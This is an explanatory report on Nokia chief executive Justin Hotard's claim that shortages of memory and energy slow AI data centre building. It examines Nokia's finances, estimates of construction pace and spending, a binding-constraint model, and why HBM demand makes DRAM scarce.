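# The Nokia chief executive's claim that supply limits slow data centre building

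## What did Nokia's chief executive say?

Nokia's chief executive, Justin Hotard, said in an interview that the industry is not building too many AI data centres, and that his customers would probably go twice as fast if they could. The American business broadcaster CNBC published the interview on its podcast The Tech Download on 5 October 2026. Nokia is a Finnish company that makes equipment for telephone networks, the internet and, increasingly, AI data centres. An AI data centre is a building full of specialised processors, with the memory, networking, power and cooling they need, where companies train AI models or run them for users. The biggest builders are the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that run data centres on the largest scale. Investors have argued since at least 2025 about whether these companies are building more capacity than they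 will ever fill with paying work.

"If we could build 2x faster, our customers could build 2x faster," Hotard said, "they probably would" (Dina, 2026, *Nokia CEO says data centres would go up twice as fast*). He named shortages of memory chips and energy. He concluded from his customers' eagerness that nobody can call the present pace overbuilding, which means building more capacity than paying customers will use at prices that cover its cost. In a longer extract in ServerNews' Russian account, *Если бы не дефицит компонентов, ЦОД строились бы вдвое быстрее, считает Nokia* (2026), he adds that all this makes him confident the expansion is still at an early stage.

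Hotard also told CNBC that even if nobody released another frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) for three years, "we could probably make tremendous progress just deploying the technology that's there ..."

Nokia's chief executive makes three claims: shortages of memory and energy are slowing construction, the present pace is not overbuilding, and the models that already exist could keep the industry busy for three years. He bases the second claim on the shortages, reasoning that builders cannot already have too much if they want more than they can get.

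### What the sentence about doubling means

Hotard was describing what his customers would want to do if they had the means. He was not reporting a measured difference in the pace of construction with and without the shortages. "2x" looks like a round number he picked to convey strong demand, and "probably" shows that he was guessing about other companies' intentions. His guess may be well informed, since Nokia sells to these companies.

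Hotard's sentence would be true in very different circumstances. A company might finish ten buildings a year and want to finish twenty. If memory and electricity became plentiful tomorrow, it might reach twenty, or it might reach eleven and then run out of electricians, or of some other part that nobody had worried about while memory was short. The sentence is true in both cases, because the company would build twenty if it could. But the two shortages he named halve the company's possible pace in the first case and reduce it by about a tenth in the second. Engineers and economists call the input whose shortage sets the pace at a given time the binding constraint, and more of any other input would not speed up building. Knowing how much a buyer wants does not show which input is the binding constraint, or how much faster building could go before another input became the limit.

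The sentence also leaves out price. A hyperscaler might want twice as many data centres at today's memory and power prices, or only at the lower prices it would pay if both were abundant. Only demand at today's prices gives much support to the view that the industry is far from building too much.

Headlines and a translation left out much of this. The headline on Dina's article, "Nokia CEO says data centres would go up twice as fast if supply allowed", omits "probably" and presents what customers would like to do as what would happen. The Russian headline goes further and attributes the whole difference to a shortage of components. The ServerNews translation of the quotation drops even the "if", so Hotard appears to state outright that his customers could be building twice as fast. A reader who saw only these versions would take it as a finding that shortages halve the rate of construction,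 but Hotard offered no figures for that.

His remark about frontier models changed in a similar way. In Dina's summary, Hotard says that demand would hold for three years without a new model, but the quoted words are about progress in putting existing technology to use. That progress could easily happen without demand holding up. Businesses might spend three useful years fitting today's models into their work and still pay too little for them to cover the cost of the buildings. Dina raised this doubt using estimates from the consultancy Bain and from a Brookings paper.

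### Where Nokia's products sit in an AI data centre

An AI data centre contains long rows of metal cabinets called racks. Each rack holds servers, and each server has several processors that carry out the enormous number of multiplications a model requires. The processors need memory to supply them with data. DRAM is the working memory in nearly all computers, including AI servers. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM chips right beside the processor, so that data reaches it quickly. A server maker that has the processors but not the memory has no complete servers to sell, so a shortage of one kind of chip can delay a whole data centre.

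Even a finished hall can't do any computing without power equipment, which brings in electricity from the grid or on-site generators and steps it down to the voltage the racks need. Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat, which pumps, chillers and fans have to remove.

The remaining part is the network, for which Nokia sells equipment. A large model does not fit on one processor, so developers spread its training over thousands. These processors exchange intermediate results at every step, so a slow link leaves expensive hardware idle. Switches direct the traffic between racks. Optical transceivers turn electrical signals into light for optical fibre, and back again. Routers and gateways pass data on to other sites. Nokia's *Solutions*, the company's product catalogue, lists switches and optics for use inside a data centre, and gateways, routers and longer-range optics for links between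 data centres. *Will “AI at the Edge” transform telecom*, on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, uses the industry terms "scale-up" and "scale-out" for growth within a data centre, and "scale-across" for joining separate sites.

Nokia does not make memory, AI processors or power equipment, so Hotard was speaking about neighbouring industries when he named the two shortages. Nokia does buy memory for its own products, though, and the jump in memory prices had hit it as well, according to a news story on the website of the stock exchange operator Euronext when Nokia reported its results in July 2026.

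The shortage of electricity, one of two that slow Nokia's customers, also brings Nokia some business. In September 2026 a Nokia executive told the trade press that scarce power influences where AI data centres are built, and that this creates demand for new fibre and optical links (Tomás, 2026, *Nokia says AI pushes optical networks into the scale-across era*). A company that cannot get enough power in one place has to build in several, or far from its other sites, and must then connect them.

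### Hotard's position and Nokia's stake in the boom

Before joining Nokia, Hotard ran the data centre and AI group at the American chipmaker Intel. In February 2025, Hogg (2025) reported in Fortune on Hotard's appointment as Nokia's first US-born chief executive, while the company was turning towards AI. Hotard started in April 2025. Nokia has since become the main networking partner of Nscale, a data centre company central to the European part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Nokia in major pivot from traditional telecom to AI, cloud infrastructure* (2025).

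AI is still a small part of what Nokia sells. Nokia's *Financial highlights in Q2 2026* (2026) breaks down net sales of €4.815 billion for April to June by type of customer, with growth at constant exchange rates:

| Customer group | Net sales (€ million) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunication providers | 3,514 | +4% |
| AI and cloud | 446 | +105% |
| Mission-critical enterprise and defence | 448 | −3% |
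| Technology licensees | 407 | +15% |

AI and cloud customers accounted for about 9% of Nokia's sales. But these figures imply that sales to them rose by roughly €230 million in a year, more than half of Nokia's total increase of roughly €400 million. The €446 million counts whatever these customers bought from Nokia. It would leave out any equipment that a telephone company buys to carry traffic between data centres, so the boom may matter somewhat more to Nokia than the table suggests.

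The share is also rising fast. AI and cloud customers accounted for 6% of group sales in the third quarter of 2025, according to the transcript of Nokia's results call on Equibles. Xinhua's *Nokia's Q3 sales rise 10 pct amid strong AI infrastructure demand* (2026) reported that sales to these customers had grown by 123% a year later, which would put their share at about 12%.

Nokia has based its plans on this growth continuing. In July the company assumed that its optical and internet-routing businesses together would grow by 18 to 20% in 2026. On 22 October, about two weeks after the podcast, Hotard forecast growth of 25 to 30% for 2027, citing demand for AI infrastructure. The shares had already risen by about 130% in a year by the time of the interview, and investors expect a lot at that price. The shares fell about 3% on the day of the October results, which a Finnish newspaper attributed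 partly to weak cash flow, Xinhua reported.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, is also a shareholder. It agreed on 28 October 2025 to buy $1 billion of new Nokia shares, and the two companies completed the deal on 13 November, according to Euronext's list of company releases. The stake was 2.90%, according to Quartr's *Nokia (NOKIA) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Nvidia and Nokia want to run mobile phone networks on AI processors, under the name AI-RAN, and to develop 6G, the next generation of mobile technology. That purpose is separate from Nokia's data centre sales, although writers often mention the two together. The deal ties Nokia to the company that gains most directly from AI spending, but it is not evidence of demand for links between racks.

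How much all this should count against Hotard's word depends on the claim. A memory shortage raises Nokia's own costs, so the company has little to gain from inventing one, and anyone can check the shortage against prices and delivery times. His view that the industry is not overbuilding deserves more suspicion, because Nokia's growth forecast and share price both depend on other people believing it. Nokia (2026) was more guarded in its half-year report, where it listed among its risks changes in customers' investment "related to their ability to monetize the network or opportunities related to AI". Such warnings are standard for listed companies, and this one is not a forecast, but it describes what would have to go wrong, which is that customers find they cannot earn enough from what they have built.

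### His earlier statements

Hotard had been making parts of this argument for a year. In an October 2025 Reuters interview, reported in The Express Tribune's *Nokia CEO compares AI rush to the 1990s internet era* (2025), he said the industry was at "the front end of an AI supercycle" and compared the moment to the rise of the internet in the 1990s. A Bank of America survey that month had found that more than half of fund managers believed AI stocks were in a bubble, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had warned of large losses. Hotard did not rule out a bubble. "Even if there's a bubble, a trough, we'll look to the longer-term trends," he said in a fuller version of the report, carried by Malay Mail (2025).

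It is odd for a supplier to find the comparison with the 1990s reassuring. The internet did grow as its promoters had promised, but many of the companies that laid fibre for it built too early and went bankrupt after 2000, and the firms that had sold them equipment lost much of their business. In his 2025 answer, Hotard allowed for such a downturn by saying that Nokia would sit out a trough.

By the summer of 2026 Hotard was talking mainly about supply. With the half-year results on 23 July, which included €2.8 billion of new AI and cloud orders, he wrote that "supply continues to be the main industry constraint" and that customers were placing longer-term orders as a result. According to the trading platform Webull, he told Bloomberg the same day that memory was the industry's biggest supply problem and that he expected shortages to last through 2027. So when he described shortages in the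 October podcast, he was repeating the diagnosis he had given shareholders ten weeks earlier.

In July he said that customers were ordering so far ahead because supply was scarce. On the podcast in October, he also gave scarce supply as his reason for saying that the industry cannot be building too much. The remarks that Dina and ServerNews quoted do not mention the trough he had thought possible a year earlier.

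## How fast are data centres being built, and what would twice as fast mean?

"Twice as fast" could mean that builders finish each site in half the time, complete twice as many gigawatts a year, or install twice as much computing power a year. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, and the industry usually measures a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw. Hotard did not say which of the three he meant, but he was discussing whether the industry builds too much, so he probably meant the yearly amount.

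These measures can change separately. Suppose a developer starts one hall every month and each takes 24 months to build, so one opens each month. If the developer cuts the building time for new halls to 12 months and still starts one a month, two halls will open each month for a year, because the last of the slow halls will finish alongside the first of the quick ones. After that, the rate returns to one a month. If the developer instead starts two halls a month and each still takes 24 months, output doubles permanently after two years.

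Computing power grows faster than gigawatts because newer processors do more calculations per watt. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates trends in AI from public data, found that OpenAI tripled its data centre power in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Each watt therefore did about a third more work than the year before. At that rate, a company could add the same number of gigawatts every year and still install about a third more computing power than the year before.

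### Gigawatts completed per year

Nobody publishes an agreed count of the data centre capacity that opens each year. The data firm Sightline Climate counted nearly 6 GW of new data centres worldwide in 2025, a record, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Latitude Media (2026) reported that developers had scheduled at least 16 GW for 2026, but by February they were building only 5 GW of it. Sightline expected 30 to 50% of the large projects due in 2026 to be late.

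SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells a competing forecast, considers Sightline's count far too low. Its article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that the top two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction on their own sites. It also argues that most of the supposedly delayed projects were never going to open in 2026, because developers had announced them without financing, a grid connection or equipment on order. SemiAnalysis's forecast for what hyperscalers would build themselves in North America by the end of 2026 had changed by only about 1% in six months. This matters for Hotard's claim because delays to projects that never had financing are not evidence of a shortage of memory or power.

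SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to criticise a competitor, but chip deliveries also suggest that Sightline missed a lot of capacity. Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100 equivalents", after the Nvidia processor that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million of these, with the chips alone drawing over 10 GW. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the stock would need over 20 GW. The stock's computing power had tripled during 2025. If its computing power per watt also rose by a third, the chips delivered that year needed roughly 11 GW of data centre capacity, nearly double Sightline's count. This is a rough calculation, and some of those chips went into older halls or were still waiting for installation.

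The property company JLL gives much bigger numbers, mostly for unfinished buildings. Its *North America Data Center Report* (2026) put capacity under construction in North America at over 35 GW at the end of 2025. *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (Steele, 2026), also from JLL, put it at 66 GW by the middle of 2026, and companies had already committed to using 95% of that. Builders had evidently started far more than they finished. But the amount under construction also grows when each building takes longer, and there are signs of that too. *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026), from the property company CBRE, describes record construction in the eight main North American markets alongside power shortages that are "extending completion timelines".

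JLL also reported that tenants "absorbed" 25 GW in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Absorption usually means newly occupied space, but tenants were signing contracts for delivery in 2028, so JLL's figure probably includes a lot of space that nobody can use yet. CBRE, which subtracts vacated space from newly occupied space, found less than 1.5 GW of absorption in its eight markets over the same six months. Total supply in those markets grew by 33.7% in a year to 10.9 GW, which implies about 2.7 GW opened. CBRE's count leaves out a great deal, including the remote sites where much of the building now happens.

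The International Energy Agency (IEA) tracks the construction of AI data centres by satellite. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of these sites more than tripled in 18 months, which means it doubled about every eleven months. If growth stays that steady, the amount added each year will also double in eleven months, so the industry would be building twice as fast in about a year despite its present shortages. JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026) forecast slower growth, with roughly 100 GW of new data centres of all kinds between 2026 and 2030, an average of 20 GW a year. That average is still around two to three times the 2025 pace, depending on which estimate for 2025 is used.

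The meaning of Hotard's "2x" therefore depends on which rate he is doubling. Forecasters already expect close to twice the 2025 rate, so he would be claiming much more if he meant twice what the industry builds in each coming year.

Sources can also differ in what their gigawatt figures include. Epoch AI often quotes IT power, which is the power available to the computing hardware alone. To get the power of the whole site, it multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for most others, mainly to allow for cooling.

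### From groundbreaking to operation

The largest AI data centres take under two years to go from empty land to a first working building, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that reaching one gigawatt takes between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction.

Amazon's campus for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, is an example of fast building. The site was farmland in early 2024, according to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, a story from the data centre tracker Cleanview. Epoch AI found no working computers there on 10 May 2025 and the equivalent of 300,000 H100 chips on 23 June, so the first phase took less than a year and a half. By March 2026 the campus had the equivalent of about 690,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that a campus of about that size has 1.1 gigawatts (GW)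 of power, so the site went from farmland to a gigawatt in roughly two years. In November 2026 it was the largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power, ahead of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW.

Less experienced developers, and projects that need new gas supplies, have had more trouble. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced these cases:

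| Site and phase | Plan | Result by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, New Jersey, first 50 MW | 4 months, from March 2025 | Half running in about October 2025, all of it in January or February 2026 |
| Cloudburst, San Marcos, Texas, first 50 MW | Running in the third quarter of 2026 | Groundbreaking in November 2025, work on the building's shell not yet begun |
| Oracle and STACK, New Mexico, whole campus | Construction from late 2025, operation from late 2026 | First power expected in 2029 |

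At the New Jersey site, a few suppliers delivered late, and the cooling equipment then took far longer to install than the building took to build. Knuhtsen and colleagues still call the 10 or 11 months the site needed very fast by the industry's standards. In New Mexico, permits and a gas pipeline caused the delay. In a memory shortage, by contrast, the hall would be ready, with power and cooling, but the servers would be missing.

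All such dates are approximate. Epoch AI works from permits, company statements and satellite images, which clouds can obscure. It assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after the roof is finished, and uses a later date if the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then.

### Computing power installed per year

Computing power is growing faster than either of the other measures. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it was growing about sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and it may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips arrive in quantity.

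On this measure, doubling the amount added each year would put the industry about nine months ahead of its present course. If the trend holds, buyers would see the same level about nine months later without the doubling.

Part of the growth in computing power comes from better chips rather than more of them. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI processors, known as TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Computing power has also grown faster than electrical power at the largest single sites. Since mid-2024, the record for electrical power has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing power every seven.

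Those figures count a chip's calculations per second, which is an imperfect measure of useful work. In November 2026, Epoch AI also estimated the world's capacity for running AI agents, allowing for memory and the links between chips. This capacity had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing power alone had grown 2.6 times. Judged by how much AI the world can run, expansion already looks very fast. Suppliers of fibre, transformers or concrete see slower growth, because their sales depend on the number of racks and buildings.

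### Spending is already up by about 80%

Capital spending is the money a company puts into long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). For 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion (Fortune, October 2026, *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*). That makes about $740 billion at the top of the ranges, or 80% more than in 2025. The plans had grown since February, when the top five hyperscalers had together announced $710 billion (GlobeSt, 2026).

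The biggest buyers are thus already close to doubling their spending in a single year. This supports what Hotard said about what customers want, since they are raising their budgets at today's prices and not only wishing for cheaper supplies. They will not necessarily get 80% more capacity, however.

Some of the extra spending goes on higher prices. The growth factor for capacity is the growth factor for spending divided by that for the cost of a gigawatt. In an invented example, if memory makes up a tenth of the cost of a site and the price of memory triples while nothing else changes, the site costs 20% more. A company that spends 1.8 times as much can then build 1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5 times as much, so an 80% rise in spending yields a 50% rise in capacity. The other 30 percentage points go to the memory makers through higher prices.

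The two figures also differ in timing. Companies pay for land and turbines and put down deposits on chips long before a site opens, so much of the 2026 spending will add capacity in 2027 or 2028. The spending totals cover everything the companies build, including Amazon's warehouses.

The spending figures still allow a rough check on scale. Epoch AI put the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion when it had about 1.1 GW, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. JLL's forecast of 100 GW included $1.2 trillion for property and $1 to 2 trillion for equipment, or $22 to 32 billion per gigawatt. At $32 billion per gigawatt, $740 billion would pay for about 23 GW, and the $410 billion of 2025 for about 13 GW. Companies other than these four are also building, so the money available is at least in proportion to the larger estimates of capacity under construction.

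Buyers can get more computing power for their money even when prices rise, because they can move to better chips. In late 2025, Nvidia's GB300 gave about 2.3 times as much computing per dollar as the older H100 and H200, according to Epoch AI's figures. A company that switched to the GB300 from the older chips could have paid more for memory and still got more computing per dollar, while opening fewer gigawatts than planned.

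### The stages of a project

To build a data centre, a developer first needs a large site close enough to fibre and near a power line, a gas pipeline or both. The developer then needs permits for building, for water and, if the site will burn gas, for air pollution. Permit times vary a lot. For the New Mexico campus, the state environment department received the applications for on-site gas power in November 2025 and planned to decide by April 2026, but then postponed the decision to July and ordered a public hearing.

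Getting power is usually the slowest part of building a data centre. A grid connection is the permission and physical link that let a site draw electricity from the public network. The average wait for one in the United States was four years in mid-2025, according to JLL figures in CommercialSearch's *Data Center Industry Sets New Records*. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that going from buying the land to a working data centre can take more than four years.

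Construction is comparatively short, typically 12 to 18 months according to Sightline. Crews build the shell (foundations, walls and roof), then install transformers, switchgear, backup power, pumps and chillers, followed by the server racks and the network that connects them. Epoch AI's 150-day allowance covers the work after the roof is finished. Before customers move in, engineers test whether the power and cooling can handle full load and whether thousands of processors can work together without dropping out.

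Many of these stages overlap. A developer can apply for permits and a grid connection at the same time, and can order transformers and chips before construction starts. Contractors on a large campus fit out one building while they pour the foundations of the next, which is why New Carlisle could run the first 300,000 H100 equivalents while most of the site was unfinished. Other steps have to happen in order, because contractors can't install servers until the hall has a roof or test the cooling until the site has electricity.

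Because the stages overlap, speeding up one doesn't always open the site sooner. Suppose the grid connection takes 48 months and construction takes 15, and the developer times the work so that both finish together. If contractors learn to build in half the time, the site still opens in month 48, and the developer breaks ground later. Satellite images would show a much faster build, and so would most published figures, which count from the start of land clearing. For the same reason, Epoch AI's "under two years" and JLL's four-year wait for grid power can both be right. Companies usually begin clearing land only when they expect to have power, and some avoid the wait by generating their own.

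### A model for judging the claim

A simple model connects the shortage of one input to the pace of the whole industry. Take every input that a data centre needs, from memory chips to electricians. Divide the yearly supply of each by the amount that one gigawatt requires. The result is the number of gigawatts that this input would allow, and the smallest of these numbers is the most that the industry can complete:

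$$C = \min_i \frac{S_i}{a_i}$$

Here $C$ is the capacity completed in a year, $S_i$ is the supply of input $i$ that reaches data centres, and $a_i$ is the amount of that input needed per gigawatt. The input with the smallest ratio $S_i/a_i$ limits how much capacity can be completed.

In this example, which uses invented round numbers, the industry can build only 10 GW of data centres this year because memory runs out first. Over the following year, the supply of memory grows by 25% and the supply of everything else doubles.

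| Input | Enough for, this year (GW) | Growth in supply | Enough for, next year (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 10 | +25% | 12.5 |
| Electrical power | 11 | +100% | 22 |
| AI processors | 12 | +100% | 24 |
| Network equipment | 14 | +100% | 28 |
| Construction crews | 15 | +100% | 30 |

The industry completes 12.5 GW next year, 25% more than this year, even though the supply of four of its five inputs has doubled. The extra processors, power and crews stand idle or go elsewhere. If buyers also spend 80% more next year, and all of that year's spending goes on the capacity they complete, the shortage makes them pay 1.8 ÷ 1.25 = 1.44 times as much per gigawatt.

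If memory were unlimited in the first year, the industry could build 11 GW before power ran out. If power were unlimited too, it could build 12 GW before processors ran out. Removing both of the shortages that Hotard named would speed up building by 20%. To double its pace, the industry would need enough of every input for 20 GW.

More memory and energy would therefore double the pace only if there were already enough of everything else to build twice as fast.

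Something close to this model did apply to AI chips in 2025. An AI chip combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Manufacturers join these parts in a step called advanced packaging. Packaging and memory, rather than logic dies, limited chip output that year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so any extra logic dies would have sat in storage.

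### Where the model is too strict

The formula treats the supply of each input, and the amount per gigawatt, as fixed. In practice companies work hard to change both.

Developers substitute one input for another. When the grid is slow, they install gas turbines or fuel cells on the site, and the supply in the model is then the sum of grid and on-site power. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply between 15 and 27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. But a site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cover breakdowns and swings in demand, and turbines are scarce too. In New Mexico, Oracle replaced its planned turbines with fuel cells in April 2026 after the turbines could not get permits in time. The fuel cells still needed gas, and the pipeline became what Knuhtsen and colleagues call the binding constraint.

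A company with stockpiled memory can build more this year than this year's supply would allow, but adding to a stockpile leaves less memory for data centres under construction. Epoch AI's chip figures count deliveries, and delivered chips may take some time to come online, so sales and working capacity can differ for a few quarters. If buyers order extra memory because they fear a shortage, their orders also make the shortage look worse than it would if they ordered only what new data centres needed.

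Redesign reduces how much of an input each gigawatt needs. Meta has put servers in tents, which need much less construction than a normal hall. The New Jersey developer used prefabricated parts to reduce work on site. In the example above, using a fifth less memory per gigawatt would raise next year's output from 12.5 to about 15.6 GW, but useful computing might not increase if the processors then have to wait for data.

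A company cannot redesign a server or build a gas plant in a few weeks, so the model is most reliable over months and less reliable over several years, when suppliers can also build new factories. Data centres can also outbid other buyers for the same parts, so their share of an input can grow even when total supply does not.

The model also treats the industry as one builder with a common store of parts, but real companies are short of different things. Sightline's analysts wrote that developers who had "locked in power and equipment contracts early" were opening capacity quickly in 2026. One of those companies may be waiting only for memory, while a competitor may have servers in storage but no electricity. Cheaper and more plentiful memory would speed up the first company at once, but not the second. The gain for the industry would depend on how many gigawatts belong to companies in each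 position, and no public count of that exists.

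## Why is memory scarce?

Memory is scarce because AI processors need a kind of DRAM that takes an unusual amount of factory capacity to make, and the few companies that make it will have little new capacity before 2028. Hotard was already calling memory the biggest supply problem in July 2026, and market figures support this. The research firm Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. If Counterpoint counts shipments in bits, as is usual, the average price per bit was about 4.5 times what it was a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04).

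### From silicon wafer to AI server

DRAM starts as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon 30 centimetres across. In a chip factory, or fab, machines build hundreds of identical chips on each wafer, layer by layer, over several months. Each chip has billions of cells, each storing one bit as electric charge. The maker tests the chips, cuts the wafer apart and discards the faulty chips. A fab can process a limited number of wafers a month, so its output of memory depends on how many bits fit on a wafer and how many of the chips work.

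Memory makers seal ordinary memory chips in packages and solder them onto a module that plugs into a server or a PC. HBM takes more work. The maker etches thousands of vertical holes through each chip, fills them with metal, grinds the chip thin and stacks eight, twelve or sixteen such chips on a base chip that exchanges data with the processor. Another factory then mounts several stacks beside an AI processor. Each processor in Nvidia's GB300 generation has eight stacks of twelve chips, or 96 DRAM chips. The server also needs ordinary DRAM for its general-purpose processors, so AI companies compete for both kinds of memory.

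### How HBM crowds out ordinary memory

A bit of HBM takes up more wafer area than a bit of ordinary DRAM, partly because the vertical connections and the circuits for the very wide link to the processor occupy space that could otherwise hold memory cells. A stack of HBM4, the latest generation, has 2,048 data connections, compared with 64 for an ordinary module. Stacking also wastes good chips, because one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer is added correctly 99% of the time, about 89% of twelve-layer stacks work (0.99¹²), and about 85% of sixteen-layer stacks do.

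A bit of HBM needs more than three times the wafer capacity of a bit of conventional DRAM, and the ratio is rising, according to S&P Global's (2026) summary of remarks by an executive at Micron, the American memory maker.

The effect on total supply follows from a short formula. Count the bits on one wafer of ordinary DRAM as one unit. If a company processes $W$ wafers, gives a share $h$ of them to HBM, and needs $r$ times as much wafer for each bit of HBM, its total output is

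$$B = W\left(1 - h + \frac{h}{r}\right)$$

HBM took 2% of memory makers' wafers in 2023 and was on course for 20% by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI is killing the cheap smartphone*. With 100 wafers and a ratio of exactly three, that shift has this result:

| Output (units) | 2% of wafers to HBM | 20% of wafers to HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DRAM | 98 | 80 |
| HBM | 0.7 | 6.7 |
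| Total | 98.7 | 86.7 |

HBM output rises tenfold, but the supply of ordinary memory falls by 18% and total memory output by 12%. The company would need 122.5 wafers to make as much ordinary memory as before. In practice, total output has not fallen because makers also process more wafers and fit more bits on each one, but the move to HBM has absorbed a good part of that growth.

The Next Web says profit explains the shift to HBM, with margins of at least 70% on HBM and 20 to 30% on ordinary DRAM. Those figures now look out of date. On its results call of 30 September 2026, Micron said steep rises in HBM prices for 2027 had narrowed the margin gap between HBM and conventional DRAM, according to 鲍's *美光电话会* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Higher HBM prices can narrow the gap only if ordinary DRAM had become more profitable than HBM. Makers therefore have less reason than before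 to move more wafers into HBM, unless AI companies pay them to.

### Prices and orders in late 2026

TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that tracks memory prices, estimated that DRAM makers took in more than $192 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 24.5% more than in the second, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). The Korean journalist 박 (2026), in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, gives TrendForce's figures for the three largest makers:

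| Maker | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 ($ billion) | Change on Q2 | Share of market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 72.8 | +19.4% | 37.8% |
| SK Hynix | 55.3 | +43.4% | 28.7% |
| Micron | 39.8 | +10.4% | 20.6% |

Samsung sold more HBM4, which raised its average price. SK Hynix gained most from higher prices for the memory it sells to American cloud companies. Those companies had already negotiated supply contracts lasting several years, and then ordered additional server memory.

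Large buyers mostly pay contract prices, which they agree with the makers in advance. The contract price of a common chip of DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, rose from about €8 in October 2025 to over €44 in September 2026 (Jakobi, 2026, *RAM-Preise*). TrendForce expected contract prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter than in the third, by 10 to 15% for conventional DRAM and 15 to 20% for all DRAM including HBM. About half of all purchases now fall under long-term agreements that cap the price, 박 reports, and makers of PCs and phones can hardly afford to pay more.

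Memory makers have already sold much of what they will produce in the next two years. SK Hynix has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Those agreements are with 14 major customers, and the company's operating margin is 80%, according to Hsiao (2026) in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*. Micron's customers had committed to over 75% of its 2027 output by the end of September, and most negotiations were already about 2028.

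Micron's contracts are unusually firm. It has signed 26 agreements, some of which run to 2031, with about $150 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. The agreements are "take-or-pay", so customers must pay even if they no longer want the memory. Customers have backed them with $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits. Buyers often order more than they need in a shortage, but they are less likely to do so when they cannot cancel.

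High memory prices also reduce how much a company can build with a given budget. The Next Web reports that DRAM accounts for more than 30% of hyperscalers' capital spending, though it names no source. If memory makes up 30% of the cost of a site and its price has risen fivefold, a site that now costs $100 million would have cost $76 million at the old memory price. Memory alone would then have made the site about 32% more expensive, and a company that spends 80% more than last year could build only about 37% more. The real effect is probably smaller, since HBM has apparently risen in price more slowly than ordinary DRAM.

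### The 414% rise in German prices

Dina's article on Hotard's interview illustrates the shortage with the retail price of DDR5 memory in Germany, which it says was "up 414% in a year". It links to The Next Web's piece on cheap phones, which gives the same number without a source. The number very probably comes from an index by the German hardware site 3DCenter. TechRadar's *RAM price crisis gets worse (again)* (2026) explains that the index averages the prices of 20 DDR5 products at German retailers.

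DDR5 memory in Germany cost about 4.1 times as much in May 2026 as in July 2025, a rise of 314%. Khan, in *DDR5 Memory Continues To Sell At A Whopping 400%+ Premium In Germany*, reported that prices were "414% up", but 3DCenter's index gives prices as a percentage of the July 2025 level. A month later Khan (2026), in *DDR5 Memory Prices Continue To Spiral Upwards In Germany*, wrote that prices had reached 419% "of July 2025 levels", and Digital Citizen's *DDR5 RAM Prices in Germany Rise to Nearly Five Times July 2025* (2026) explains that August's figure of 486% means 4.9 times the old price.

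The number was roughly right by the time Dina used it in October, but only because prices had kept climbing. Günsch found in *Speicherpreise im Check* that memory kits in German shops cost on average more than five times as much in mid-October 2026 as in mid-September 2025, a rise of over 400%. One 32-gigabyte kit went from €87 to €489. Hyperscalers do not buy in shops, but the contract price of DDR5 chips rose by about as much.

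### Why makers add capacity slowly

A modern memory fab costs $15 to 20 billion, according to The Next Web, and it can take years before enough of its chips work. On its June 2026 results call, Micron said construction is slow partly because of permits and a shortage of skilled tradespeople. New fabs also need a better electricity supply, so the power shortage Hotard describes worsens the memory shortage. Micron broke ground on a fab in Idaho in September 2022 and, by the end of 2025, expected its first wafers in mid-2027, nearly five years after breaking ground.

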